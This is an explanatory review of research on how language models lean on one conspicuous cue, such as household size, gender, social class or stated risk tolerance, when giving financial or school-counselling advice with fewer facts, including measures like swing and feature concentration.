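# When language models fall back on a single salient cue as information disappears

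## What does it mean to fall back on a single cue?

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on money, health, work and the law. Most of their questions require weighing several facts together. But people leave facts out or state them loosely, and the model often answers anyway. One conspicuous detail, such as the size of a family or a famous name, can then determine the answer. Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers study a related one called shortcut learning, in which a neural network learns to rely on an easy feature, which works only as long as that feature and the right answer go together.

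Suppose someone asks a model what share of their savings to put in stocks. The longest version of the request gives eight financial facts (income, savings, debt, monthly spending, job security, investing experience, willingness to take risk, and the number of years before the investor needs the money) and also mentions that the household has five members. A shorter version gives only income, savings, debt and household size. The shortest gives only household size. The person and the question are the same each time. If household size changes the recommendation more in the shortest version than in the longest, the model has fallen back on it. An experiment that removes facts in steps like these while keeping the detail being tested has a *graded disclosure* design.

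### Conspicuous cues and good ones

A *cue* is any piece of information in the input that can shift a judgment, so all nine items in the long request are cues. The *weight* of a cue is how far the judgment moves when that cue changes by a fixed amount and the others stay the same. (The "weights" inside a neural network are different; they are the numbers that training adjusts.) Psychologists have long modelled human judgment as a weighted sum of cues. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that such sums fit people's judgments quite well, although people with considerable experience of the same task can weigh the same cues very differently.

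How much weight a cue deserves depends largely on its *validity*, which is how often it points to the right option when it distinguishes between the options. The simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) computes validity as the number of right calls divided by the total number of right and wrong calls. Suppose that, in 60 of every 100 pairs of investors whose households differ in size, the one with the smaller household can afford more risk. Household size then has a validity of 0.6, a little better than a coin toss. A *salient* cue is one that is conspicuous or easy to use, whether or not it is valid.

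Household size is an awkward case because its usefulness depends on what else the prompt includes. A bigger household tends to have bigger bills and less room for losses. But income and monthly spending already capture most of that information, so household size adds little when the prompt states both. It becomes informative again if spending is removed.

Some valid cues mislead under particular conditions. Kahneman (2002) used the example of mountains in his Nobel lecture. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a good cue to distance, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Observers know whether the day is hazy but mostly fail to correct for it.

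Some salient cues are irrelevant to the decision. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. Before each choice, the model looked at an image and described what it brought to mind, having been told that the image had no bearing on the investment. The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones, though the effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models than in the older ones.

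*Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* (Platzer and Bröder, 2012) separated salience from validity in an experiment with people. Its everyday example is nervous behaviour in a police interview, a salient sign of lying with a validity close to zero. In the experiment, students memorised what ten suspects in an invented murder case had worn, then judged from memory which of two suspects was the likelier killer. In the pictures, the coat stood out most and the bag least. When the coat was also the most valid cue, 71% of participants used take-the-best, a rule that decides by the most valid cue that tells the options apart. When the bag was the most valid cue and the coat the least, only 29% did so, and about half combined the cues instead. The groups had 17 people each, so the percentages are rough. Nobody in the second group decided by the most salient cue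 alone, so although salience led people to consider a poor cue, they did not fall back on it as their only cue.

### How facts go missing

The investor's income can drop out of the judgment in several ways, and a fallback means something different in each.

Information may be missing because the investor didn't mention it. In a study of AI financial advice described by Stanford's business school, people with low financial literacy wrote prompts that conveyed less about their finances and got less personalised advice. Simulated users who followed that advice ended up nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60.

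The investor may also be vague, and write "a decent income" instead of a figure. That still gives some information, and a careful adviser would use it. A fact can also look exact but be noisier than it seems. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked at a US panel in which the same people answered a four-level question about their willingness to take financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Four in ten chose a different answer the second time, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.47. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some of those people had really changed their minds.

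An investor may also state their income precisely, but in the fourth paragraph of a long message about a divorce. No information is missing, but the model has to find the figure and give it appropriate weight. Zheng regards this as the normal situation in AI financial advice, where relevant signals are mixed with stories, emotions and earlier preferences.

Finally, the model may be able to get the fact with extra effort, by asking the investor or looking something up. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave models acting as financial advisers a web search tool. The models never used it when it was merely available, used it for 0.7% of clients when encouraged to, and used it for 99.9% when required to. Those searches were about interest rates and markets, not the client, but the results suggest that a model may do little to fill a gap unless it is required to.

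When the investor has withheld everything else, household size may be the best guide the model has. But if income is stated in paragraph four, or the model could learn it by asking one question, relying on household size means the model failed to use or ask for better information.

### Measuring the influence of a cue

The most direct measure is the *swing*, the change in the model's answer when only the cue changes, in the units of the answer. If the model recommends 58% in stocks for a household of one and 54% for an otherwise identical household of five, the swing is 4 points. Bakshi and colleagues measured the swing for the risk question by giving seven current models the profiles of 800 real households, once with the person's 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. The recommended stock share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, depending on the model, while repeating an identical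 prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. That average includes households that gave the same answer both times. Among those whose answer changed, the swing was 24 to 35 points, so a swing is hard to interpret without knowing how far the cue moved.

A different measure is the cue's *share of explained variation*. Across a population of investors, it is the fraction of the explained variation in their recommendations that comes from the cue, here household size. It depends on the cue and on everything else that varies.

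*Feature concentration*, or FC, summarises all the shares at once. Ross and Lo adapted it from the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Give each of k inputs a share s of the total importance, so that the shares add up to 1. Then

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The index is the sum of the squared shares. Three inputs with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, while three equal shares give 0.333. With k inputs, the index ranges from 1/k, when the model uses them all equally, to 1, when it uses only one. It does not show which input dominates, so a model that relies mostly on household size and one that barely uses it could both score 0.815.

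A model's answers don't show these shares directly, so Ross and Lo collected each model's advice for 1,000 synthetic clients, fitted a simpler statistical model (a "surrogate") to it, and measured the importance of each input in the surrogate. Next to every FC they report R², the proportion of the variation in advice that the surrogate predicts, because a surrogate that predicts badly reveals little about the original model, even if its importance is concentrated in a few inputs. For the share of the portfolio that GPT-4o put in equities, the surrogate predicted well and FC was 0.780. Risk tolerance had 88.2% of the importance, and 0.882 squared is 0.778, so that one input accounted for almost all of the index.

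FC also depends on how importance is computed. For example, one of two unrelated inputs might have three times the effect of the other on a common scale. If importance is measured by variation explained, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and FC is 0.82. If it is measured by coefficient size, which Ross and Lo use for one of their two types of surrogate, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and FC is 0.625.

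These measures can differ widely in a graded disclosure experiment. Suppose a model applies one fixed rule to the investor's request and ignores whatever the prompt leaves out. Half of the investors live in small households and half in large ones, and the rule recommends 4 points less in stocks for the large ones. Household size then contributes a variance of 4 to the recommendations (half the gap, squared). Each of the eight financial facts independently contributes a variance of 12.

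| What the model sees | Swing for household size | Its share of explained variation | FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight facts and household size | 4 points | 4% | 0.117 |
| Three facts and household size | 4 points | 10% | 0.28 |
| Household size alone | 4 points | 100% | 1 |

With m facts in view, the share is 4 / (4 + 12m). The numerator stays the same, but the denominator shrinks as facts are removed, because a fact absent from every prompt cannot make one recommendation differ from another. When nothing else varies, household size accounts for all the variation, however small. FC rises for much the same reason. Its floor, 1/k, increases from 0.111 with nine inputs to 0.25 with four and 1 with one. A chart of the last two columns would look like a dramatic fallback, even though the investor with the large household loses the same 4 points throughout.

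The swing also shows a difference that the share and FC do not. If the swing in the bottom row were 20 points, household size would matter five times as much, but the share would still be 100% and FC would still be 1.

The swing has its own weakness as a measure because it shrinks whenever a model's advice becomes more uniform. When Bakshi and colleagues added a client's answers to three everyday investing questions, the swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six of the seven models. But recommendations also became more alike across clients, and the ratio of the swing to the spread of recommendations showed no detectable change for six of the seven, so the smaller swing may not mean steadier advice.

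### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A language model *falls back* on a cue when that cue gains influence over its decision as other facts disappear. Ross and Lo use "heuristic collapse" for a different pattern, in which a model decides mostly by one cue even when it has every fact. Evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other, since in both cases a single cue largely determines the decision.

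In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) asked 33 models for investment advice, using prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less in equity funds than men. Richer information about the investor narrowed this gap but didn't close it. This is evidence of the fallback, because the word influenced the advice more when the model had less other information. Even then, the word never came close to determining it.

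Ross and Lo found that models can rely heavily on one cue even when they have full information. The client profiles included age, income, savings, debt and dependents, yet risk tolerance still had 88.2% of the importance for GPT-4o's equity allocations and 55.3% for those of the newer GPT-5.4. This isn't fallback, because no information was missing, and a model can behave this way at every level of disclosure without ever falling back. Another model might weigh all nine of the investor's details evenly and rely on household size only once the others are removed, which would be fallback.

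### Economy or failure

Much of this draws on an older psychological idea called *attribute substitution*. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

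One experiment Kahneman cites for this idea resembles the investor's situation. Psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The experimenters had told them that the sketch was based on tests of dubious validity, so they should have relied on the sizes of the fields. Instead, their rankings almost perfectly matched (a correlation of 0.97) those of another group who had judged only how much Tom resembled a typical student in each field. In the investor's case, the hard question is how much risk this person can bear, and the easier one might be how cautious large families usually are.

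Zheng's experiment shows why it is uncertain whether anything like this happens in a language model. The images shifted the models' choices but barely changed their stated estimates of the probability that the stock was a good one, which stayed close to the correct values. This looks more like a model failing to act on the right answer than one answering the wrong question. However, when Zheng asked for the probability immediately after showing the image, the estimates shifted too.

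Falling back on household size may therefore be reasonable, or it may be a failure. Household size is some evidence of how much an investor spends, so when the prompt no longer gives spending, an adviser who estimates it from household size (statisticians call this *imputation*) should give household size more weight. If the model is doing the same, the swing should grow only as far as household size predicts the missing facts, and a worthless cue, such as one of Zheng's images, should have no influence however little information the prompt contains. The model may instead give the cue more weight because it is the conspicuous information that remains. In that case, a worthless cue would also gain influence, and a valid one would gain more than its validity justifies.

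## How much more does a cue count as facts are withdrawn?

Two experiments from 2026, one on investment advice and one on school counselling, measured the fallback by varying how much information the prompt disclosed. In both, a person's background influenced the models' answers at least twice as much when the prompt contained little else. But some cues gained far more influence than others, and some models hardly changed. In a few cases, adding facts reversed the direction of a cue's effect without making it smaller.

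### Investment advice, from eight facts to none

In *Thin Evidence, Thick Priors*, Balasubramanian (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, what share of their money investors should hold in equities. The study paired each of 100 financial profiles with each of 138 personas, which describe who the investor is, including their gender and household size. Each pair appeared under seven disclosure conditions, ranging from eight financial facts to none, for a total of 96,600 prompts.

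The main result is that recommendations for two personas with identical finances differed by an average of 4.78 percentage points when the prompt gave all eight facts and 10.34 points when it gave none. For someone with $50,000 to invest, changing only the persona would move about $2,400 into or out of stocks with all eight facts and about $5,200 with none. This average gap is similar to the swing, but it measures the influence of identity as a whole because two personas can differ in several ways at once. The 138 personas form 9,453 pairs for each profile in each condition.

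The gap therefore grew by a factor of 2.16 (95% interval: 1.69 to 2.79). The interval is wide for such a large experiment because many of the prompts are related or identical. A prompt with no financial facts doesn't depend on which profile it came from, so the 13,800 prompts in that condition include only 138 different ones. Balasubramanian counted duplicates once and resampled related prompts in groups, which gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

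Most of the increase had already happened when one fact remained. Removing the first seven facts widened the gap by about 3.3 points, to about 8.1 points, or 1.69 times its size at full disclosure. Removing the last fact added another 2.3 points. The gap also depends on which fact remains. Stating only the investor's appetite for risk brought it into the range that Balasubramanian saw with two to seven generic facts. This fits Ross and Lo's finding that models set equity allocations largely by risk tolerance. The number of facts in a prompt is therefore only a rough guide to how much identity will affect the answer.

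Balasubramanian also reports that identity explains 5% of the within-profile variation in advice at full disclosure and 96% with no disclosure. This variation consists of the differences among the answers that a single financial profile receives across the 138 personas. Finances are constant within a profile, so differences in finances do not explain the other 95% at full disclosure. "Identity" here probably covers the effects a persona has consistently across profiles. The remaining 95% would then be a mixture of randomness in the model's answers and persona effects that depend on the profile, as when a large household matters only for an investor who is in debt.

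With no facts in the prompt, all 100 profiles produce the same prompt for a given persona, so profile-dependent effects can't arise. Answers can then vary only with identity or at random. If the model answers identical prompts consistently, identity's share will be close to 100% however small the gap between personas, as it was for household size in the earlier worked example.

On the same reading, though, the consistent influence of identity may have grown by much more than a factor of 2.16. If identity accounts for 5% of the variance at full disclosure, its consistent effects are about 22% as large as the total spread (the square root of 0.05). Those effects alone would produce a gap of roughly 1 point at full disclosure and roughly 10 points with no facts. This rough calculation assumes that the variance share and the gap describe the same spread of answers. If it is right, much of the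 original 4.78-point gap came from effects specific to one profile or from noise that would also appear if the model answered the same prompt twice.

All of these figures come from one small model that is more than two years old, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

### School counselling, from a label to a school record

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and two DeepSeek models. They told each model to act as an experienced school counsellor and gave it 900 short descriptions of students in situations such as college advice, selection for gifted programmes and repeated absence.

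Each description came in 15 versions. One called the person simply "a student", and the other 14 added a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The models answered three multiple-choice questions about each version, each with four options scored from 1 to 4, which produced 243,000 answers. The measure of bias was the average score for students with a given label minus the average score for the unlabelled student.

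The descriptions had nine levels of information. At the lowest level, the model saw only the label and the decision it had to make. The next level added some background but no grades or praise. Vague descriptions called the student hardworking or disengaged and gave no figures. Concrete descriptions gave a grade average, an attendance rate and a disciplinary record, which could be strong, weak or average. The remaining two levels combined good figures with unfavourable teacher comments, and poor figures with favourable ones.

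The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. Social class labels had the largest effect, which also fell the most, from 0.31 when the model saw only the label to 0.08 when it also saw an average school record. The effect of racial labels fell from 0.15 to 0.06. An average shift of 0.31 would result if about three in ten students received an answer one step higher or lower. The values of 0.06 to 0.08 may reflect almost no bias, because chance differences in either direction raise an average that ignores direction.

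For some decisions the effect was much larger. In graduation planning, when given only the label, the models scored low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of almost one step on a four-step scale. In college counselling, low-income students scored 0.42 points below and affluent students 0.47 above. Other labels raised scores in some situations and lowered them in others. First-generation students scored 0.42 points above the unlabelled student on questions about a parent conference, while students from immigrant families scored 0.34 below on selection for gifted programmes.

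Adamczyk and colleagues tested 756 combinations of label, situation and information level, and found a statistically significant bias in only 111 of them (14.7%) after correcting for the number of tests. So the averages combine a few large effects with many that are small or absent.

The nine levels differ in tone as well as in how much information they give, which complicates the comparison between vague and concrete descriptions. When the description was vague and negative, nearly every label raised the scores. For gifted programmes, African American male students scored 0.56 above the unlabelled student with the same description, and Asian female students scored 0.52 above. The two groups differed by only 0.04, so having a label mattered far more than which label it was. If the 0.19 average for vague descriptions includes these cases, as it seems to, part of it reflects leniency towards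 any student whose background the prompt mentions. The drop from 0.31 to 0.08 for social class is better evidence of a fallback, because when the models had only the label, they moved the scores of affluent and low-income students in opposite directions.

Adding text does not necessarily reduce a label's effect. In college counselling, Asian female students scored 0.36 above the unlabelled student when the model saw only the label and 0.46 above when it also saw some background. The background included details such as how long the student had been at the school, which are of little use for advising on college.

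Adding facts reversed the bias on one question, which concerned whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort (a low score) or from outside circumstances (a high one). With a vague, positive description, the models scored students from immigrant families and working-class students 0.25 and 0.23 points lower than the unlabelled student, attributing more of their difficulties to a lack of effort. With an average school record, the models scored them 0.30 and 0.29 points higher. The label's effect was therefore slightly larger with the school record than with the vague description. One possible reason is that a student's background can excuse a mediocre record, whereas a description of a hardworking student contains nothing to excuse. If so, what a label implies depends on the facts around it, and it makes little sense to speak of the label having a single weight that grows or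 shrinks.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 showed no significant bias for 13 of the 14 labels, so it relied little on them to begin with. Grok 4.1 Fast drew the sharpest distinctions by social class. DeepSeek Reasoner still favoured labelled students by an average of 0.29 points when it saw an average school record, while the other models were close to zero. DeepSeek's other model, from the same release, stayed near the average for the group. Fuller information therefore reduces a label's influence in most of these models but not all.

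The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not ask for the missing grades. Randomness explains little of the pattern. When Adamczyk and colleagues ran the label-only prompts five times on one DeepSeek model, the scores from different runs correlated at 0.89.

### Models from late 2026

Bakshi and colleagues came closest to a graded disclosure test on models from late 2026. They varied a client's answer to a question about risk in two sets of profiles. The fuller set described American households by age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. The thinner set described participants in a Swiss and German study by country and education, and gave everyone the same age band and amount of savings.

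In the thinner profiles, the risk answer moved the recommended stock share by 11.2 to 17.7 points, depending on the model, which is close to the swing in the fuller ones. But relative to the spread of recommendations across clients, the swing was larger, at 0.59 to 0.65 times the spread in the thinner profiles compared with 0.43 to 0.52 times in the fuller ones. This is consistent with the models treating the answer much as before but having fewer other reasons to distinguish between clients.

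The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets involve different people and different questions. The Americans chose among four statements, while the Europeans rated themselves from 0 to 10. The comparison also concerns a cue that financial advisers are supposed to use. It is still unknown whether household size or social class gains influence in these newer models when facts are withdrawn.

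### How much real users leave out

How much these results matter in practice depends on how much people tell a model. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from MIT's business school, gives as a typical prompt one from someone asking where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards. That person mentions two amounts but not their age, income, debts, other savings or attitude to risk. This is much closer to the bottom of the scale in Balasubramanian's experiment than to the top. These respondents were asked to describe their finances, so people typing a quick question at home may well say less.

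Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 to 89. In one version, the model received prompts that ordinary respondents had written, with the simulated person's details substituted for the respondent's own. In another, it received an "academic prompt" that stated the person's complete financial position and set out assumptions about the economy. The academic prompt led to steadier spending over a lifetime and less reliance on simple rules of thumb. But it also asked for regulated professional advice and referred to theories of financial planning, which may explain some of the improvement, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of supplying more facts.

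Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model recommended a lower share in equities for prompts written by women than for those written by men. To separate the effect of what people write from the effect of their stated gender, they took prompts that didn't mention gender and added a random label such as "I am a man". The label accounted for about a third of the difference, and differences in the prompts themselves accounted for the other two-thirds.

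Some of those differences were in vocabulary, with women more often using words like "family" and "grocery" and men more often using "strategy" or "crypto". According to Stanford GSB, the model responded to the first group of words with more cautious advice and to the second with more aggressive advice. These words may reflect real differences in people's needs, but in a prompt with few financial facts, a passing mention of groceries can also become a cue about how much risk to take, even if the writer never meant it as one.

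### Facts that cost something to look up

In both graded disclosure experiments, the researchers decided which facts the model would see. A model that can look things up partly decides this itself. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models shop for coffee in a simulated store. The models had to request each piece of information about a product separately. Requests were free in some sessions and cost a simulated $10 each in others. Some instructions clearly asked for the lowest price per weight, while others stated the goal more vaguely.

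| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |
| Vague wording | 89% | 29% |

The percentages show how often, on average, the models chose the product with the lowest unit price. A vague goal made little difference when information was free, and a cost for information made a moderate difference when the goal was clear. The two together lowered the average by 65 percentage points from the best case.

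The models' requests show how this happened. When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, they often skipped the weight of the package and also the cents in the price, which the store listed separately from the dollars. They couldn't calculate a unit price without the weight, so they must have chosen on some other basis. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, but the models could still omit the weight when Wadi and Ma listed the price as a single figure.

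Nordqvist reports which facts the models requested but not how much each one influenced their choice, so this is only indirect evidence that they fell back on the visible price. The 29% is also not simply an error rate, because a vague goal leaves room for other reasonable choices, and $10 is a lot to pay for information about a bag of coffee. But the shopping models did decide without a fact they could have requested, much as Ross and Lo's advisers left an optional web search unused.

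### One cue or several?

The influence of identity can rise because one cue takes over or because several each gain a little. In Balasubramanian's experiment, household size was the only attribute whose influence grew reliably as financial facts were removed. An earlier conference version of the study reported changes for other attributes, but most lost statistical significance in a stricter analysis.

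The stricter analysis treats the 700 prompts that share a persona as related. A claim about gender, for example, depends on comparing personas, and there are only 138 of them. Counting every prompt as separate evidence makes that comparison look much more certain than it is. In the stricter analysis, gender has a small effect even when the prompt contains all eight facts, and there is no reliable sign that the effect grows as facts are withdrawn.

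That makes household size the best-supported single cue, but it doesn't prove that household size accounts for the whole increase. With 138 personas, modest increases in the influence of several other attributes could go undetected and together explain part of it. Gender seems to contribute little. Balasubramanian found that a simple linear test could identify the persona's gender from the network's internal activity at every layer, but removing the direction that encoded gender at five of those layers left the overall gap between personas unchanged. The network may also carry information about gender in other ways, so this doesn't fully rule out an influence.

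When the prompt contained no financial facts, the model's one-line rationales still cited incomes, debts and savings, and these invented finances were unfavourable more often for larger households. This pattern is consistent with the model using household size in place of the missing facts, although a rationale doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer.

Cues other than household size can also shape the finances a model invents. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o advise fictional Indian clients and estimate their finances, which the prompts never mentioned. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) reports that in prompts testing gender, the model gave men 60.1% more in starting wealth, income and savings combined than comparable women. Because no prompt included finances, these results can't show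 whether gender's influence grows as facts are withdrawn.

The school-counselling results look more like several cues gaining influence together, since class and race labels both had more effect when the model had little other information. But each student had only one label, apart from those that combined race and gender, so no prompt tested race against class. The experiment shows that many cues can gain influence when nothing else is available, but not whether one would dominate if a prompt contained several.

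Bakshi and colleagues come closer to testing competing cues. They left the risk answer, normally the leading cue, in the prompt but told the models that it wasn't very reliable. In the fuller profiles, four of the seven models then gave it less than half its usual weight, while GPT-6.1 Sol kept 91% of that weight. Most of the lost weight went to one other fact, the client's age. For Mistral Large 4, the spread in recommendations due to age doubled, from a standard deviation of 8 points to 16, while the spread due to financial assets rose only from 3.0 to 3.3.

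In the profiles with less information, age couldn't become the dominant cue because all the clients were in the same age band. With the warning, most of the models moved towards a middling recommendation for every client. More than half of these clients had rated their willingness to take risks at 0, 1 or 2 out of 10, and for them Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the recommended share in stocks by 25 points.

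## Do models lean on one cue even when the facts are all there?

Withholding facts makes some cues count for more, but a single cue can also dominate when the prompt is complete, and missing information can't fully explain those cases. The most direct evidence is Ross and Lo's finding that risk tolerance largely determined the models' equity advice, although economists disagree about whether this is a fault. Other experiments show that a model can find a fact in a document, or estimate a probability correctly, and still barely use it in its decision.

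### How much of the advice depends on risk tolerance?

Ross and Lo gave each of their 1,000 fictional clients one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive, and also varied the clients' finances and family circumstances. They chose the combinations with Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of every characteristic and keeps the characteristics nearly uncorrelated. The correlations between age, income, savings, debt and dependents were all below 0.07.

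Four GPT models then acted as financial advisers. For each client, a model divided a portfolio among products from a list of 20, ranging from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to growth stocks and cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes and fitted a separate surrogate for each class. They tried a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a form of linear regression, and kept whichever better predicted the allocations for clients left out of the fitting.

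If feature concentration (FC) and R² are both high, the surrogate has captured how the model allocates money, and the allocation depends on very few facts. A high R² with a low FC means the model uses many facts.

Risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the importance in GPT-4o's equity allocations. The FC was 0.780 and the R² was 0.882, so this probably reflects how the model itself allocates money. The matching digits are a coincidence, since R² measures how well the surrogate predicts and the 88.2% measures how much its predictions depend on risk tolerance. The results for cash and savings were similar, with an FC of 0.683, an R² of 0.827 and 82.4% of the importance on risk tolerance.

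FC was also high for tax-advantaged accounts, at 0.704, but the dominant fact there was whether the client had an education goal. The product list included a college savings plan, which is mainly useful to people saving for someone's education. An adviser could reasonably rely on that one fact and recommend the plan only to those clients. A high FC is therefore a reason to check which fact dominates, but it isn't enough to show a failure.

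GPT-5.4 relied less on any single fact. Risk tolerance had a 55.3% share in its equity allocations, which puts FC between 0.31 and 0.51, depending on how the other facts shared the rest. For cash and savings, the client's liquid assets had the largest share, at only 29.8%. Model size made less difference than one might expect within this generation. Risk tolerance's share for equities was 53.5% in the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 68.9% in GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model.

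Rounding may have hidden some small influences. GPT-4o gave every allocation as a multiple of 5%, so an adjustment for income of only one or two percentage points might not have appeared in the final answer.

### Clients whose facts are unrelated

The near-zero correlations make the analysis easier to interpret. If older clients were also more cautious, an allocation that fell with age might reflect age, caution or both, and the surrogate could not reliably separate them.

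Real clients differ from Ross and Lo's synthetic ones, whose sampling can pair an income of $15,000 with savings of $8 million and makes an aggressive investor as likely to be 75 as 25. Suppose that, among real clients, age and risk tolerance correlate at −0.4, and an adviser sets the equity share in strict proportion to risk tolerance. The advice will then also correlate with age at −0.4, although the adviser never looked at age. Relying on one cue harms these clients less than the synthetic ones, because the cue carries some of the same information as the facts the adviser ignored.

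The 88.2% also depends on the mix of clients. Ross and Lo balanced the four levels of risk tolerance, so risk tolerance varied widely. If most clients called themselves moderate, it would vary less, and its share would fall even under the same rule. Ross and Lo suggest repeating the test with profiles drawn from real household surveys.

### Web search helps unevenly

Requiring the models to search the web for interest rates and market conditions reduced GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance for some asset classes but not others. Risk tolerance's share of the importance fell from 82.4% to 42.1% for cash and savings, but only from 88.2% to 80.8% for equities, and it hardly changed for bonds. Ross and Lo's text reports a 16% rise in FC for equities, but with a leading share of 80.8%, FC must have fallen by about 12% to 16%. Risk tolerance's share for equities dipped to 51.1% in GPT-5.4 and rose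 to 62.5% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

Ross and Lo interpret the reductions as a sign that the models were using more of the client's characteristics. This is possible, but the surrogates were also less accurate in most asset classes when the models searched. If search results add noise to the allocations, a random forest can spread some importance over facts that have no real effect. The portfolios of all three GPT-5.4 models also became more alike across clients, which is hard to reconcile with more personal advice.

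### Is it wrong to follow stated risk tolerance?

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg's team found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate, given modern portfolio theory.

The simplest version of that theory supports them. It sets the share of a portfolio in stocks as follows:

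share in stocks = (expected stock return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

Suppose stocks are expected to return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 16% (a variance of 0.0256). An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should then hold about 78% in stocks, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should hold about 39%. Risk aversion is the only term that differs between clients, because they all face the same market. An adviser who followed this formula perfectly would have an FC of 1.

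The formula leaves out wages, debts and when the client needs the money. Ross and Lo's reply mainly concerns these omissions. Rules on suitable advice require an adviser to consider both a client's *willingness* to take risk and their *capacity* for it, which depends on their resources, their timeline and how soon they might need cash. A 30-year-old with a secure salary and a 60-year-old with large debts who needs the money in five years may both call themselves aggressive investors, but the older client could not recover from a large loss. A model that relies almost entirely on stated risk tolerance would recommend nearly the same equity share to both.

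Ross and Lo also argue that stated risk tolerance poorly measures even willingness, because people overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses. In the survey data used by Bakshi and colleagues, four in ten people changed their answer within two years, which supports this. But the argument about capacity is stronger, since it would apply even if everyone reported their risk tolerance perfectly.

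Neither argument shows how much weight capacity should get, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client. Their reply is therefore more convincing against GPT-4o, where other facts made up less than 12% of the importance for equities, than against GPT-5.4, where they made up almost 45%.

Advice can also look good overall while neglecting a relevant fact. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) judged GPT-4's portfolios suitable and found that their risk-adjusted past performance matched that of a professionally managed benchmark. Yet the portfolios were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon", a main component of capacity.

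Some evidence points to the same neglect in other settings. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, describes a test that posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The models ignored the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Models seem to handle age better. Vereckey reports that AI advice leads people to take less risk as they get older, although it often fails to adjust properly when they lose their jobs.

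### Two leading facts in newer models

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. It gave each model 1,000 client profiles, five times each, and had it choose one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in equities. The profiles varied in nine ways, four of them financial (risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income).

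Agliata and Hasso fitted a statistical model to each AI model's recommendations, then measured how much worse it fitted when they removed one fact. A larger number in the table means the fact did more to explain the recommendations.

| Fact removed | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
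| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |
| Marital status and dependents | 52 | 50 | 33 |

Risk tolerance still mattered most, but time horizon was close behind, and everything else mattered far less. Since time horizon is part of a client's capacity for risk, Ross and Lo's objection applies less to these models. The improvement may come from the newer models or from the test, which offered only three portfolios and three widely spaced horizons of 5, 15 and 30 years.

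The other facts in the table have low numbers, but they still affected the advice for clients close to the line between two portfolios. Agliata and Hasso considered one such client, a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000. They estimated a 36.5% chance that Gemini would recommend the most aggressive portfolio to him, which fell to 19.7% if he was married with dependents. These facts could not change the advice when a client's risk tolerance clearly favored one portfolio. GPT 5.5 always recommended the most cautious portfolio to clients who called themselves conservative, whatever their income or horizon.

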